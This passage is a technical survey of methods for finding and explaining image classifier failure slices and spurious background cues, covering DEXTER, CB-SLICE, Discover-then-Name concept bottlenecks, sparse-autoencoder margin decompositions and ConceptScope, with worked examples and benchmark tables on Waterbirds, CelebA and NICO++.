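This path is so long that the signal often fades. Carnemolla and colleagues therefore track the word with the lowest average loss so far and also train the soft prompt to make BERT predict that word. In a test on 30 ImageNet classes, this addition raised the average score for activating the target class from 24 to 44 with one-word prompts and from 12 to 75 with longer ones.

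For slice discovery, they ran the one-word search four times per class and excluded the words already found. On a Waterbirds classifier, they obtained these words:

| Class | Words |
|---|---|
| Landbird | fence, woods, jungle, backyard |
| Waterbird | seas, sea, lake, harbor |

None of the eight words names a bird or a part of one. This is good evidence, but not proof, that the classifier responds to scenery. A generated picture of a lake may well contain ducks, and those ducks could raise the waterbird score. For the blond class in CelebA, the words were "woman", "person", "head" and "girl".

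To turn the words into slices, the researchers average the CLIP text embeddings of each class's four words and compare every dataset image with both averages. If an image labelled landbird is closer to the waterbird average, they assign it to the slice of landbirds on water. This step needs images and class labels, so only the search for words works without data.

DEXTER also differs from LADDER in that it defines slices without using any classification errors on real photographs. Like a FACTS slice, a DEXTER slice is only a proposed conflicting group.

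Carnemolla and colleagues instead evaluate the slices by using them as group labels for group DRO. The retrained classifier reached 90.5% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 91.3% on CelebA. The true group labels gave 89.9% and 90.0%, with standard deviations of more than a point. The discovered slices are therefore good enough for retraining, but because they do as well as the true groups on this measure, it can hardly show which of two good descriptions is more accurate.

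*UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for gradients by having language models rewrite the image prompt using only the classifier's output probabilities. This would suit a model behind an online service, but the search works less well when the classifier relies on textures or other cues that are hard to put into words.

### How CB-SLICE finds the concepts behind an error

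CB-SLICE, by Konforti and colleagues, instead audits a concept bottleneck model, a classifier whose intermediate steps already have names. The model's concept encoder predicts concepts such as "black bill" or "lake" from the image, and its label predictor then computes the class from those predictions alone. For Waterbirds, the concepts are 112 properties of the bird and four backgrounds.

Such a model allows direct interventions. A researcher can change "lake" from present to absent, leave everything else alone and see whether the predicted class changes.

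CB-SLICE begins by looking for the concepts that move the output most on misclassified validation images. Let $\hat c_i$ be the predicted probability that concept $i$ is present, and let $\hat y$ be the predicted class probabilities. The expected change from intervening on the concept is

$$T_i = (1-\hat c_i)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\hat y_{\hat c_i=0} \,\|\, \hat y\big) + \hat c_i\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\hat y_{\hat c_i=1} \,\|\, \hat y\big)$$

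where $\hat y_{\hat c_i=0}$ is the prediction after setting the concept to absent and $\hat y_{\hat c_i=1}$ the prediction after setting it to present. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they move apart. The formula weights each intervention by how likely the encoder considers that value.

Suppose the encoder gives "lake" a probability of 0.8 in a picture of a landbird, and the model wrongly predicts "waterbird" with a probability of 0.9. The label predictors in these experiments receive each concept as a yes or no, so "lake" is already set to present, and setting it to present again changes nothing. If setting it to absent lowers the waterbird probability to 0.4, the divergence between the new and old predictions is about 0.75. The score is this divergence multiplied by the 0.2 probability that "lake" is absent, or 0.15.

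If the encoder had assigned the lake a probability of 99%, the same intervention would have scored only 0.0075. The formula thus gives higher scores to concepts that are both influential and uncertain, and it can rank a confident mistake low even when correcting it would repair the prediction. A change that makes the answer worse also counts as much as one that makes it better.

Using only misclassified images, Konforti and colleagues average the concept scores within each true class and keep the ten highest-scoring concepts for that class. They describe each image by its logits for these concepts, $\ln\big(\hat c_i/(1-\hat c_i)\big)$, which spread out the probabilities near 0 and 1. They then cluster the images in this space with a Gaussian mixture.

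Similar logits would not be enough to give a slice one kind of mistake. Two landbirds could both have the predicted concept "medium size", correctly for one and wrongly for the other. The training therefore adds two losses,

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{mixture}} + \lambda\,\big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{true}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{predicted}}\big)$$

which reward clusters whose membership predicts the images' true concept labels and the model's predicted ones. A slice should then contain birds that are, for example, small but that the encoder reads as medium-sized.

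Finally, CB-SLICE names each slice by intervening on the concepts again, this time measuring how much each intervention changes the probability that an image belongs to the slice. The concepts with the largest average effect become the slice's keywords. Each keyword records whether the model predicted the concept as present or absent, and whether that prediction was correct. The concepts that most affect slice membership may not be the ones that contribute most to the wrong class. The earlier selection only ensures that every candidate concept affects the class prediction for some of the errors.

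When the encoder has predicted all of a slice's keywords correctly, the errors must have another cause. Konforti and colleagues built a small dataset in which the model adds two handwritten digits, and they coloured 90% of the images showing two 1s red. The bottleneck models got every red pair right and every uncoloured pair wrong. On one uncoloured slice, the encoder had predicted both digits correctly, but the label predictor had been trained on too few uncoloured examples of that combination. More images of the rare combination should help with a slice like this, whereas a slice with wrongly predicted concepts needs a better encoder.

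### The re-run baselines

Konforti and colleagues ran five other methods on the same models, including k-means, which clusters images by similarity and ignores errors. They used two versions of the bottleneck models, one with sequential training, where the encoder is trained before the label predictor, and one with joint training, where both are trained together. The table gives average Precision@10 over five runs. MetaShift is a collection of cat and dog images in which cats usually appear indoors and dogs outdoors.

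| Dataset | Model | Domino | GEORGE | HiBug2 | Spotlight | k-means | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ordinary network | 53% | 34% | 25% | 5% | 5% | – |
| Waterbirds | sequential bottleneck | 72% | 22% | 20% | 5% | 11% | 78% |
| Waterbirds | joint bottleneck | 62% | 18% | 25% | 0% | 9% | 83% |
| CelebA | ordinary network | 61% | 55% | 60% | 25% | 20% | – |
| CelebA | sequential bottleneck | 63% | 49% | 55% | 0% | 17% | 92% |
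| CelebA | joint bottleneck | 64% | 41% | 40% | 10% | 12% | 84% |
| MetaShift | ordinary network | 75% | 64% | 40% | 7% | 12% | – |
| MetaShift | sequential bottleneck | 70% | 83% | 60% | 20% | 21% | 82% |
| MetaShift | joint bottleneck | 86% | 84% | 50% | 13% | 15% | 91% |

CB-SLICE scores highest in every comparison except on the sequential MetaShift model, where GEORGE ties with it. It scores 95% and 100% on the digits. The comparisons do not include FACTS.

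Domino's 53% on the ordinary Waterbirds network is far below the 100% that Yenamandra and colleagues reported. One reason is surely that Konforti and colleagues used a validation set with the same skew as the training set, in which only 155 of 2,877 landbirds are on water and 44 of 819 waterbirds are on land. This is a harder and more realistic test than the balanced one.

Another reason may be the number of slices, since more slices give a method more chances of a good match. On Waterbirds, CB-SLICE had ten slices, while an automatic criterion gave Domino four, although its designers fitted 25. HiBug2 also ran in a modified form, using annotated concepts instead of ones from a vision-language model and searching all classes at once.

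We can work out from the group accuracies how well a plain table of true and predicted labels, which did well against Domino earlier, would have done here. The joint model misclassified about 38 landbirds, 30 of them on water, and 57 waterbirds, 16 of them on land. Picking ten errors at random from each class would give precisions of 79% and 28%, or 54% on average. For the sequential model, the average is 59%. Domino beats these averages by 8 and 13 points, and CB-SLICE by 29 and 19, so CB-SLICE's clustering clearly adds information that the labels lack.

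Konforti and colleagues also measured what share of the whole matched slice, not just its top ten images, belongs to the known group. CB-SLICE reached 70% and 76% on the two Waterbirds bottlenecks, against 17% and 24% for Domino. Much of this gap comes from CB-SLICE leaving out correctly classified images. The plain table of errors would score 59% and 54% without any clustering.

The small number of errors also limits what the Waterbirds scores can show. The joint model made only about 95 mistakes, which CB-SLICE divides among ten slices, so an average slice has fewer than ten images.

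In the CelebA rows, the task is to predict the person's sex, and the paper names blond men and women with heavy makeup as the two failing groups. But in its accuracy figures, the bottlenecks do well on women with lipstick (98%) and badly on women without it (about 70%). The paper may have misnamed the second group, but the mismatch leaves some doubt about what the CelebA scores measure.

### Bird size and the landbirds on water

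In the CB-SLICE experiments, the bottleneck models correctly classified 82% of landbirds on water with sequential training and 81% with joint training. A water background is therefore not enough to cause an error, although the usual account blames the water for this group's failures.

In one slice of landbirds that the model misclassified as waterbirds, the leading keyword was a wrong prediction of "medium size". Konforti and colleagues found in the annotations that about 94% of the birds labelled medium-sized are waterbirds and about 5% are landbirds. Practically all medium-sized birds with a lake behind them are waterbirds. So when the encoder predicts "medium size" and a lake background for a landbird, it gives the label predictor a combination of concepts that almost never occurred with landbirds in the label predictor's training.

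The background still matters. The joint model got 19% of landbirds on water wrong but only 0.3% of those on land, so its error rate was more than 50 times as high on water. Water probably puts a landbird at risk of being misclassified, while other mistakes, such as a wrong size, help determine which birds the model gets wrong.

The background may even cause the mistake about size. The concept encoder takes the whole image as input, and medium-sized birds mostly appeared on water in training, so it could have learned to predict "medium size" partly from the water. Intervening on the size concept shows how a wrong size affects the predicted class, but not why the encoder got the size wrong. A simple first check would be to compare how often the encoder overestimates the size of landbirds on land and on water.

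The finding is also about the bottleneck models and may not carry over to an ordinary classifier. Konforti and colleagues' ordinary network recognized 75% of waterbirds on land, compared with 48% and 64% for the bottleneck models. Someone who trains a bottleneck model to audit another network may diagnose errors that only the bottleneck model makes.

### Captions from outside and concepts from a list

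Konforti and colleagues object that outside captions have no connection to the classifier's own reasoning, and they warn that the captioning model may have its own biases. For a slice of women the classifier mistook for men, Bias-to-Text produced the keyword "native" and Domino produced "man". An engineer who trusted the keyword "native" might collect the wrong photographs.

The objection is strong against methods that present the caption as the explanation, but weaker against LADDER, where the language model only proposes attributes and the classifier's error rate determines which ones to keep. A false hypothesis can survive if the similarity score sorts the images badly, but a bad guess by the language model does little harm by itself. DEXTER's words are even more closely connected to the classifier because the classifier's gradients guide the search, although the image generator also affects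 what each word looks like.

CB-SLICE avoids the problem by using concept labels prepared in advance, which is a demanding requirement. "Lake" can appear among its keywords because people had already labelled the backgrounds. If a hospital's classifier relied on a watermark and watermarks were not among the labelled concepts, CB-SLICE could not name the cue. At best, the watermark would show up as unexplained mistakes about other concepts. Konforti and colleagues acknowledge that missing or noisy concepts may make the method less effective.

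CB-SLICE sometimes relies on outside models too. For MetaShift, most of the concept labels came from CLIP, which labelled each concept as present or absent in each image. The bottleneck's prediction does depend on its concepts, but the meaning of a concept such as "sofa" depends on which images CLIP labelled as containing one.

The evidence that CB-SLICE's explanations are more accurate is also weak, because it only compares each method's keywords on selected slices. A test on new images, like the one Johnson and colleagues ran for Domino, would have been more convincing. Such a test could use images of landbirds that look medium-sized on a lake.

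A list of labelled concepts misses any cue that nobody has thought to label. One option is to build the concept bottleneck from the latents of a sparse autoencoder and name the latents afterwards.

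## Tracing one wrong prediction to latents: the Discover-then-Name bottleneck

Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) built a bottleneck of this kind in *Discover-then-Name*, and several later systems extend it or try to fix its weaknesses. A concept bottleneck model normally starts from a list of concepts that someone thinks the task needs. *Discover-then-Name* instead uses an SAE to find the concepts CLIP already represents, names the latents, and then trains a classifier on them. The classifier only computes a weighted sum of the latents, so its mistakes are unusually easy to break down by latent.

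### Building the bottleneck

The main version uses CLIP's ResNet-50, which turns a whole image into one vector of 1,024 numbers, so there are no patches to average. Rao and colleagues trained an SAE with 8,192 latents on the images of CC3M, a large collection of captioned web pictures.

Discover-then-Name compares each latent's output direction with the CLIP embeddings of 20,000 common English words and names the latent after the best match. Some of these names are wrong or vague.

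The SAE then stays fixed, and each new task gets its own linear layer, the head. The head computes a score for every class $c$ from the latents' activations $h_j$:

$$s_c = \sum_j w_{c,j}\, h_j + b_c$$

Another L1 penalty, on the weights $w_{c,j}$, makes each class depend on fewer latents. Rao and colleagues trained their heads without the bias $b_c$, though *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) includes one when it restates the method.

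On ImageNet, the bottleneck reached 72.9% accuracy, compared with 73.3% for a linear classifier on the original CLIP vectors. The gap was larger on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes (67.5% against 70.3%). The latents evidently keep most, but not all, of the information that a linear classifier uses.

### The margin, latent by latent

Suppose the true class is $t$ and the head predicts the wrong class $p$. The margin is the wrong class's score minus the true one's, and subtracting the two sums term by term gives

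$$m = s_p - s_t = \sum_j (w_{p,j} - w_{t,j})\, h_j + (b_p - b_t)$$

The head scores the wrong class higher than the correct one whenever the margin $m$ is positive. Each latent contributes its activation times the difference between its weights for the two classes, and these contributions plus the bias difference add up to exactly $m$.

Take an invented photograph of a landbird on a lake, with two active latents and no bias. The weight differences are waterbird minus landbird.

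| Latent | Weight difference | Activation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| beak | −1.5 | 1.0 | −1.5 |
| water | +1.2 | 2.0 | +2.4 |
| Margin | | | +0.9 |

The margin is positive, so the head predicts "waterbird", with a probability of about 71%. Without the water latent, the margin is −1.5, the probability drops to 18% and the prediction is right. The beak latent has the larger weight, but the water latent is so strongly active that it affects the margin more.

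Rao and colleagues explain real mistakes in a similar way, by listing the latents that contribute most to the predicted class. The bottleneck misclassified a water jug in one ImageNet photograph as a lemon, and the top latents were "yellow", "fruits" and "balloons". It also misclassified a photograph of a lagoon as a natural lake. The top latent was "canoeing", although there was no canoe. They suspect that CLIP or the bottleneck had learned to associate canoes with lakes.

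Such a list can mislead because it ignores the true class. "Canoeing" might raise the scores for "lagoon" and "lake" equally. The difference between its weights for the two classes would then be zero, so it would not have contributed to the mistake, however high it ranked on the list. For diagnosing errors, it is better to decompose the margin between the two classes' scores.

### Waterbirds without the background latents

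For a test with known cues, Rao and colleagues used Waterbirds-100, a harsher version of Waterbirds in which every training image shows landbirds on land or waterbirds on water. The test set has both backgrounds for both classes. They kept only the five largest weights for each class and used the names of the ten latents to sort them into bird latents and others. For landbirds, the bird latents were "sparrow", "parrot" and "crow", and the others were "forest" and "clic". For waterbirds, the bird latents were "gull" and "ducks", and the others were "landing", "beach" and "canoeing".

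They then removed either the five non-bird latents or the five bird latents and reported no retraining in between. The table gives the accuracy for each test group.

| Test group | All ten latents | Bird latents only | Non-bird latents only |
|---|---|---|---|
| landbird on land | 98.6% | 96.8% | 95.0% |
| landbird on water | 71.3% | 86.6% | 28.5% |
| waterbird on land | 57.5% | 71.3% | 28.8% |
| waterbird on water | 93.3% | 91.4% | 85.8% |
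| all images | 82.8% | 89.4% | 60.8% |

With the usual test group sizes, removing the non-bird latents cut the errors in the two conflicting groups from about 920 to 486 and added about 50 elsewhere. This is direct evidence that the head relied on those latents. Because all five were removed at once, the result doesn't show how much of the harm came from "beach" and how much from "clic", and it's unclear from the name "clic" what that latent represents.

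In the middle column, where only bird latents are left, the head still got 28.7% of waterbirds wrong on land, compared with 8.6% on water. The birds on the two backgrounds should be much alike, so the background must be changing how strongly latents such as "gull" and "sparrow" fire. Removing the latents named after scenery therefore did not remove the background's influence. Similarly, the margin of −1.5 in the invented example is what the head would output without the water latent, which may differ from what it would output for the same bird photographed on land.

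### Why removal can backfire

In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) tried the same repair on bottlenecks whose concepts are phrases scored by CLIP, with worse results. They asked six people to remove the concepts that looked spurious, and average worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 25.8% to 13.9%, though the results varied widely between sessions.

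Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026), in *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*, removed the background concepts from a non-linear bottleneck. Accuracy on landbirds on water rose from 58.0% to 97.7%, but accuracy on waterbirds on water fell from 89.3% to 36.1%. The edited model was calling most of the birds landbirds. (Their linear version supposedly scored 0% on both conflicting groups and 100% on the other two. That is how a perfect background detector would score, which makes it a strange result for a model without background concepts.)

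Enouen and Galhotra suspect that a bottleneck with only 10 to 30 concepts leaves the useful ones unused while the shortcut is available. But Rao and colleagues' head had just ten latents, and removing the shortcut still helped. How often each concept is active may matter more than the number of concepts. CLIP gives every phrase some score on every image, so deleting "lake" lowers nearly all the waterbird scores, including those of birds nowhere near a lake, and moves the dividing line between the classes. An SAE latent is zero on most images, so deleting it doesn't change their scores.

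Retraining the head on the remaining concepts can readjust the decision boundary, but the shortcut can also return through those concepts. In Enouen and Galhotra's example, the retrained model used "water" and "bamboo" in place of the background concepts they had removed, and average worst-group accuracy reached only 33.2%. Their method uses the scores of the deleted concepts to reweight the training images so that background and class are no longer correlated, and it blends pictures of the unwanted concepts into some images. This raised average worst-group accuracy to 51.9%.

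### From one image to a failure slice

A single explained error may be a fluke. To describe a class, Rao and colleagues average each latent's contribution over the class's images. They also run k-means on the latent activations, which produces sensible groups such as farming scenes. Neither method uses information about errors, but the margin makes it easy to add.

Let $E$ be the landbirds that the head calls waterbirds and $C$ the landbirds it gets right. For each latent, compute

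$$D_j = (w_{p,j} - w_{t,j})\,\Big(\underset{E}{\mathrm{mean}}\; h_j - \underset{C}{\mathrm{mean}}\; h_j\Big)$$

The biases cancel, so the $D_j$ add up to the difference between the average margins of the two sets. Latents with a large positive $D_j$ separate the errors from the successes.

The comparison with correct images is necessary because a latent that fails to fire contributes zero and never appears in a list of contributions. Suppose a leaf hides most of a landbird's beak, so that the beak latent is at 0.2 and the water latent is at 0.5. The margin is −0.3 + 0.6 = +0.3, and water appears to cause the error. But if correctly classified landbirds typically have the same 0.5 for water and 1.0 for the beak, their margin is −0.9. $D_j$ is then zero for water and +1.2 for the beak, so the hidden beak accounts for the whole difference.

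An average can still mix several causes. The alternative is to ask, for each wrong image, which single latents would reverse the prediction if someone removed them. These are the latents whose contribution exceeds the margin. Here are three misclassified landbirds, again invented, with a third latent for grey plumage:

| Image | Beak | Water | Grey plumage | Margin | Removal that corrects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
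| A | −1.5 | +2.4 | 0 | +0.9 | water |
| B | −0.6 | 0 | +0.8 | +0.2 | grey plumage |
| C | −1.5 | +1.2 | +0.5 | +0.2 | either one |

Images A and C go into a candidate slice for water, and B and C into one for grey plumage.

When two latents represent nearly the same thing, removing one at a time can miss their effect on a prediction. If "beach" contributes 0.5 and "lake" 0.6 to a wrong class's margin of 0.9, removing either one leaves the prediction wrong, but removing both corrects it. The waterbird class in Rao and colleagues' classification head had "landing", "beach" and "canoeing", so it makes sense to test related latents together as well as individually.

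These candidate slices contain only errors, so a researcher still has to measure the error rate on all landbird images in the audit set that activate the latent.

### What later bottlenecks changed

The original dictionary is coarse. Rao and colleagues found no latents for fine details such as the body parts of birds, which they attributed to the size and nature of CC3M, so the "beak" latent in the invented example is rather optimistic. Users also cannot choose which concepts an SAE learns. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) addresses this by pruning latents that are hard to interpret or of little use for steering a model, and adding concepts that the user specifies.

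*Concepts from Representations* (2026) has a multimodal language model name each latent from the images that activate it most. A language model then scores the names, with instructions to mark down shortcuts such as backgrounds, and the method discards the latents whose names score low. This filtering is reasonable when building a new classifier but would be a poor way to audit one, since an auditor is looking for the shortcut latents it removes.

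Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026), in *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*, object to naming latents after discovering them, because the labels may be too broad or too simple. They instead describe each embedding with a fixed vocabulary of text concepts, so each concept's meaning is clear from the start, but a cue missing from the vocabulary is again hard to find.

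Two other systems start from an existing model. *AnyBottle* (2026) keeps only the SAE concepts needed for a teacher model's behaviour. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) trains its SAE on the black-box classifier's features, uses a multimodal language model to name the concepts and annotate images, and trains a new bottleneck on the result. Using the classifier's own features brings the concepts closer to the original classifier, but the new bottleneck is still a second model.

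### Auditing the existing classifier itself

It is also possible to skip the second model. *SALVE* (2025) trains an SAE on the last pooled layer of a ResNet-18, just before the classifier's own linear layer. *SALVE* ranks latents by their average activation in each class, but the margin can be taken apart here too, with one extra term. Let $z$ be the network's features, $d_j$ the output direction of latent $j$, and $e$ the part of $z$ that the SAE fails to reconstruct. If $v$ is the wrong class's weight vector minus the true one's, then

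$$m = \sum_j (v^{\top} d_j)\, h_j + v^{\top} e + (b_p - b_t)$$

Any constant offset in the SAE's decoder adds a fixed amount to the last term. The equation is exact, but $v^{\top}e$ has no name and no top images. Suppose the margin is +0.9 and the latents add up to −0.3. The unexplained part then contributes +1.2 and causes the error by itself, so every named latent could look harmless. Anyone using this method should report that term next to the latents.

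Even when an SAE explains 90% of the variance, the remainder is typically about a third as long as the features' deviation from their mean, since $\sqrt{0.1} \approx 0.32$. If much of the remainder lies along $v$, it can determine the prediction in a close case. Rare cues are probably overrepresented in it, because failing to reconstruct a watermark that appears in a handful of training images barely increases the SAE's training loss.

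Measurements of the damage vary a lot. *Steering Sparse Autoencoder Latents to Control Dynamic Head Pruning in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that replacing an embedding with its reconstruction changed accuracy by −0.12%. Even a drop this small could hurt a small group. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the Waterbirds training set, so if the figure means 0.12 percentage points and all the new errors fell on that group, its accuracy would drop by ten points.

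*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports less reassuring results for CLIP's second layer. One SAE explained 82% of the variance with about 250 active latents per patch, but using its reconstruction raised the model's loss from 3.41 to 4.52. By the usual measure, this SAE still "recovers" 91% of the loss, because deleting the layer's output would raise the loss to 16.3. A denser SAE kept the loss at 3.48, but it had nearly 1,500 active latents per patch, too many for a person to read through.

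Reconstruction alone can change predictions, so an experiment that removes concepts needs a full reconstruction as a control. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) compares the original embeddings, a reconstruction from all the learned concepts, and a reconstruction without the spurious ones. On Waterbirds, the full reconstruction kept roughly the original average accuracy, and removing the background concepts improved worst-group accuracy by 22.6%.

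If the SAE sits on an earlier layer, the rest of the network is no longer a weighted sum, and the exact decomposition is gone. The usual substitute is a gradient, which measures how fast the margin changes as the features move a little in a latent's direction:

$$\text{contribution of latent } j \approx h_j\, \big(\nabla_z m\big)^{\top} d_j$$

This is reliable for small changes, but switching a latent off may be a large one. Suppose the later layers respond to water only until its activation reaches 1.0, so that

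$$m = -1.5\, h_{\text{beak}} + 2.4\, \min(h_{\text{water}},\, 1)$$

With the beak at 1.0 and water at 2.0, the margin is +0.9, as before. Slightly raising or lowering the water activation doesn't change the margin, so the gradient is zero and the formula gives water a contribution of zero. But removing the water latent still lowers the margin to −1.5 and corrects the prediction.

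## Finding biased backgrounds in the training data: ConceptScope

Every method so far needs a trained classifier. ConceptScope, which Choi and Lim presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, needs only the training images and their class labels. It looks for properties that appear unusually often with a class but don't help define it. For example, about 75% of ImageNet's leatherback sea turtle photographs show a beach and only 15% show the turtle underwater, so a classifier could learn to recognize sand and still do well on most of them.

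Researchers audited image datasets before they used SAEs to do it. *REVISE* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) measures how a dataset portrays objects, people and places, and leaves users to judge which imbalances are a problem. ConceptScope automates part of that judgment by using CLIP to estimate how relevant each property is to the class.

### Building the list of concepts

Choi and Lim trained their SAE on the second-to-last layer of CLIP ViT-L/14, using ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. This version of CLIP cuts each image into patches 14 pixels wide. Each patch vector has 1,024 coordinates, and the SAE has 32 times as many latents, or 32,768.

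The researchers kept 3,103 latents, about a tenth of the original number. They averaged each latent's activation over an image's patches and discarded the latent if this average never exceeded 0.5 on any image, because weaker latents did not show a clear concept. They also discarded latents whose average over the whole training set exceeded 0.1, because those fired on too many images to represent a specific concept. GPT-4o named the remaining latents from their five top images, with everything outside the latent's region hidden, for about $7 in total. The names are only for human readers and are not used in later steps.

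Because averaging favours large regions, the 0.5 rule could easily remove small cues. A watermark on 8 of the 256 patches would need an average activation above 16 on those patches to pass, while a beach that covers half the image would need just over 1.

### Hiding a concept, or everything else

Choi and Lim edit images to distinguish concepts that belong to a class, such as a turtle's shell, from those that only accompany it, such as sand. They locate each concept with a coarse mask made from a latent's activations on the 16 × 16 patches. They then use the mask to hide either the concept or everything else, and check how well the edited image still matches the class name.

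Let $\mathrm{sim}(x, y)$ be the cosine similarity between CLIP's embedding of image $x$ and its embedding of the class name $y$. Concept $j$ then gets two scores, necessity and sufficiency:

$$N_j = \underset{x}{\mathrm{mean}}\; \frac{\mathrm{sim}(x,\, y)}{\mathrm{sim}(x \text{ without } j,\; y)}, \qquad S_j = \underset{x}{\mathrm{mean}}\; \frac{\mathrm{sim}(\text{only } j \text{ in } x,\; y)}{\mathrm{sim}(x,\, y)}$$

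Both averages use 128 randomly chosen training images of the class. Necessity is high if hiding the concept makes the image match the class name less well, and sufficiency is high if the concept alone matches the class name about as well as the whole image does. The alignment score $A_j$ is the average of necessity and sufficiency.

In their conference slides, Choi and Lim illustrate this with a sea turtle image that has a similarity of 0.9. Hiding one concept lowers the similarity to 0.3, which gives a necessity of 3.0. Keeping only that concept raises it from 0.9 to 0.95, which gives a sufficiency of about 1.05. The alignment score is therefore 2.025.

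Real scores are much closer together. In a photograph of a freight car, the original similarity was 0.25. Hiding the region of the "freight train" latent lowered it to 0.20, and keeping only that region raised it to 0.27. The necessity is therefore 1.25 and the sufficiency 1.08, so the alignment score is about 1.17. Hiding the railroad tracks or the graffiti barely changed the similarity, and keeping only one of them lowered it. Across datasets, the concepts that ConceptScope assigns to the class average 1.01, and the others average 0.87.

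### Target, context and bias concepts

For each class, Choi and Lim compute alignment scores for only the 20 concepts with the highest average activation, since the rest are hardly present. A concept is a target concept, such as the turtle's shell, if

$$A_j \ge \mu + \alpha\sigma$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the alignment scores for that class. All the others are context concepts. The researchers choose $\alpha$ to separate the high scores from the low ones as cleanly as possible. Over six datasets, $\alpha = 0$ was best on average, although $\alpha = 1$ was slightly better for ImageNet and Waterbirds.

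The other threshold picks out the bias concepts, which are context concepts that are unusually strong in the class. The strength $f_j$ of a concept is its average activation over all the training images of the class. It counts as a bias concept if

$$f_j \ge \mu' + \sigma'$$

where $\mu'$ and $\sigma'$ are the mean and standard deviation of the strengths of the class's context concepts.

Suppose the turtle class has five context concepts, with invented strengths of 0.30 for sand, 0.08 for underwater scenes, 0.04 for people, 0.02 for grass and 0.01 for rock. The mean is 0.09 and the standard deviation about 0.11, so the threshold is about 0.20, and only sand is a bias concept.

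If all five strengths were a tenth as large, sand would still be the only bias concept, because the threshold would shrink with them. The rule is therefore a poor measure of how common a background is in absolute terms. Most classes will have a few context concepts that are much stronger than the others, and so at least one bias concept, however carefully someone collected the images. In the real-world datasets that Choi and Lim examined, classes had an average of 2.45 bias concepts.

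The rule also doesn't account for the other classes. If half of all landbirds and half of all waterbirds were on water, water could pass the threshold in both classes, even though it wouldn't help tell them apart. Anyone using ConceptScope to look for spurious cues should therefore compare a concept's strength across classes before calling it spurious.

### Checking the latents against labels

All of this depends on whether the latents detect the right things. To check, Choi and Lim used six datasets with labelled properties. For each property, they took the latent that best identified it in a sample of training images, chose an activation threshold and measured how well the latent detected the property in the test images. They compared the latents with two captioning models, BLIP-2 and LLaVA-NeXT, using a language model to decide whether each caption implied the property. The table gives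 F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and reach 1 only if both are perfect.

| Property (dataset) | ConceptScope | LLaVA-NeXT | BLIP-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (Caltech101) | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Textures (DTD) | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Backgrounds (Waterbirds) | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| Facial attributes (CelebA) | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Emotions (RAF-DB) | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| Actions (Stanford40) | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.66 |

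The captions often missed details. One described a blond man's hair only as "light-colored". But the comparison favours ConceptScope, because it used labelled images to choose the latent and the threshold, and the captioning models had no such images. The scores show that a good detector exists among the latents, but not that a user without labels would find it.

Waterbirds has four kinds of background, and the chosen latents detected them with an average precision of 81% and an average recall of 77%. If each kind covers a quarter of the images, the gap in error rates measured with such a latent would be a little under three-quarters of the true gap, by the earlier formula for imperfect latents, which is enough to notice a serious problem. The result for textures is more worrying, since texture is a common spurious cue. Choi and Lim attribute the weaker scores on textures and emotions to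 what CLIP encodes.

The masks have to be accurate too. If the mask for sand also covers part of the turtle, hiding the "sand" will make the image match the class name less well, and sand will look more necessary than it is. Choi and Lim compared the masks with hand-drawn outlines of 150 categories in 2,000 images from ADE20K, a collection of annotated scenes. The SAE's masks had an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.399, compared with 0.302 for LLaVA-NeXT's attention maps and 0.098 for BLIP-2's. The SAE did well on large regions such as lakes and worse on small objects, which a grid of 16 × 16 patches cannot outline precisely. Its score is still far from perfect, so individual alignment scores probably contain a fair amount of error.

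### How ConceptScope retrieves mammals on grass

Choi and Lim compared ConceptScope with Domino and FACTS on the benchmark that Yenamandra and colleagues built. In its NICO++ part, each class has a usual context in the training images: rock for mammals, grass for birds, dim lighting for plants, water for waterways, outdoor scenes for landways and autumn for airways. The test set has 50 images for every combination of class and context.

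Suppose the known group is mammals on grass. ConceptScope identifies grass as a bias concept of the bird class in the training set. It then ranks the 300 mammal images in the test set by how strongly they activate the grass latent. Precision@10 is the share of the top ten that show mammals on grass. The final score averages this over every class and every context that belongs to another class.

The table's results for the other methods come from Marani and colleagues, so some differ from those that Yenamandra and colleagues published. ViG-Bias here is the same as FACTS, except that before computing an image's CLIP embedding, it blanks out the regions that a heatmap marks as unimportant for the classifier's prediction.

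| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | NICO++ 75% | NICO++ 90% | NICO++ 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 90% | 87% | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| FACTS | 100% | 100% | 55% | 60.8% | 61% |
| ViG-Bias | 100% | 100% | 60% | 66.7% | 65% |
| ConceptScope | 100% | 100% | 72.9% | 73.1% | 74.0% |

Waterbirds and CelebA cannot separate the top three methods, so the evidence for ConceptScope comes from NICO++, where it leads FACTS by 12 to 18 points. That lead may understate ConceptScope's advantage, because FACTS is scored on the best match among its 36 slices per class. On average, 17% of ten mammals picked at random would be on grass, which makes Domino's 24% look poor, but the best of 36 such random slices would average about 44%. ConceptScope usually has only a few bias concepts per class to choose from, so it benefits much less from this kind of luck.

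But ConceptScope solves an easier problem. FACTS has to infer from the behaviour of a trained network which mammal images belong together. ConceptScope already has a latent for grass, learned from ImageNet, and only has to find the images that activate it. Any good grass detector would score well, whether or not the classifier fails on grass. The result is good evidence that the latents recognize backgrounds in a new dataset, but it isn't evidence that ConceptScope finds a classifier's failures better than FACTS does.

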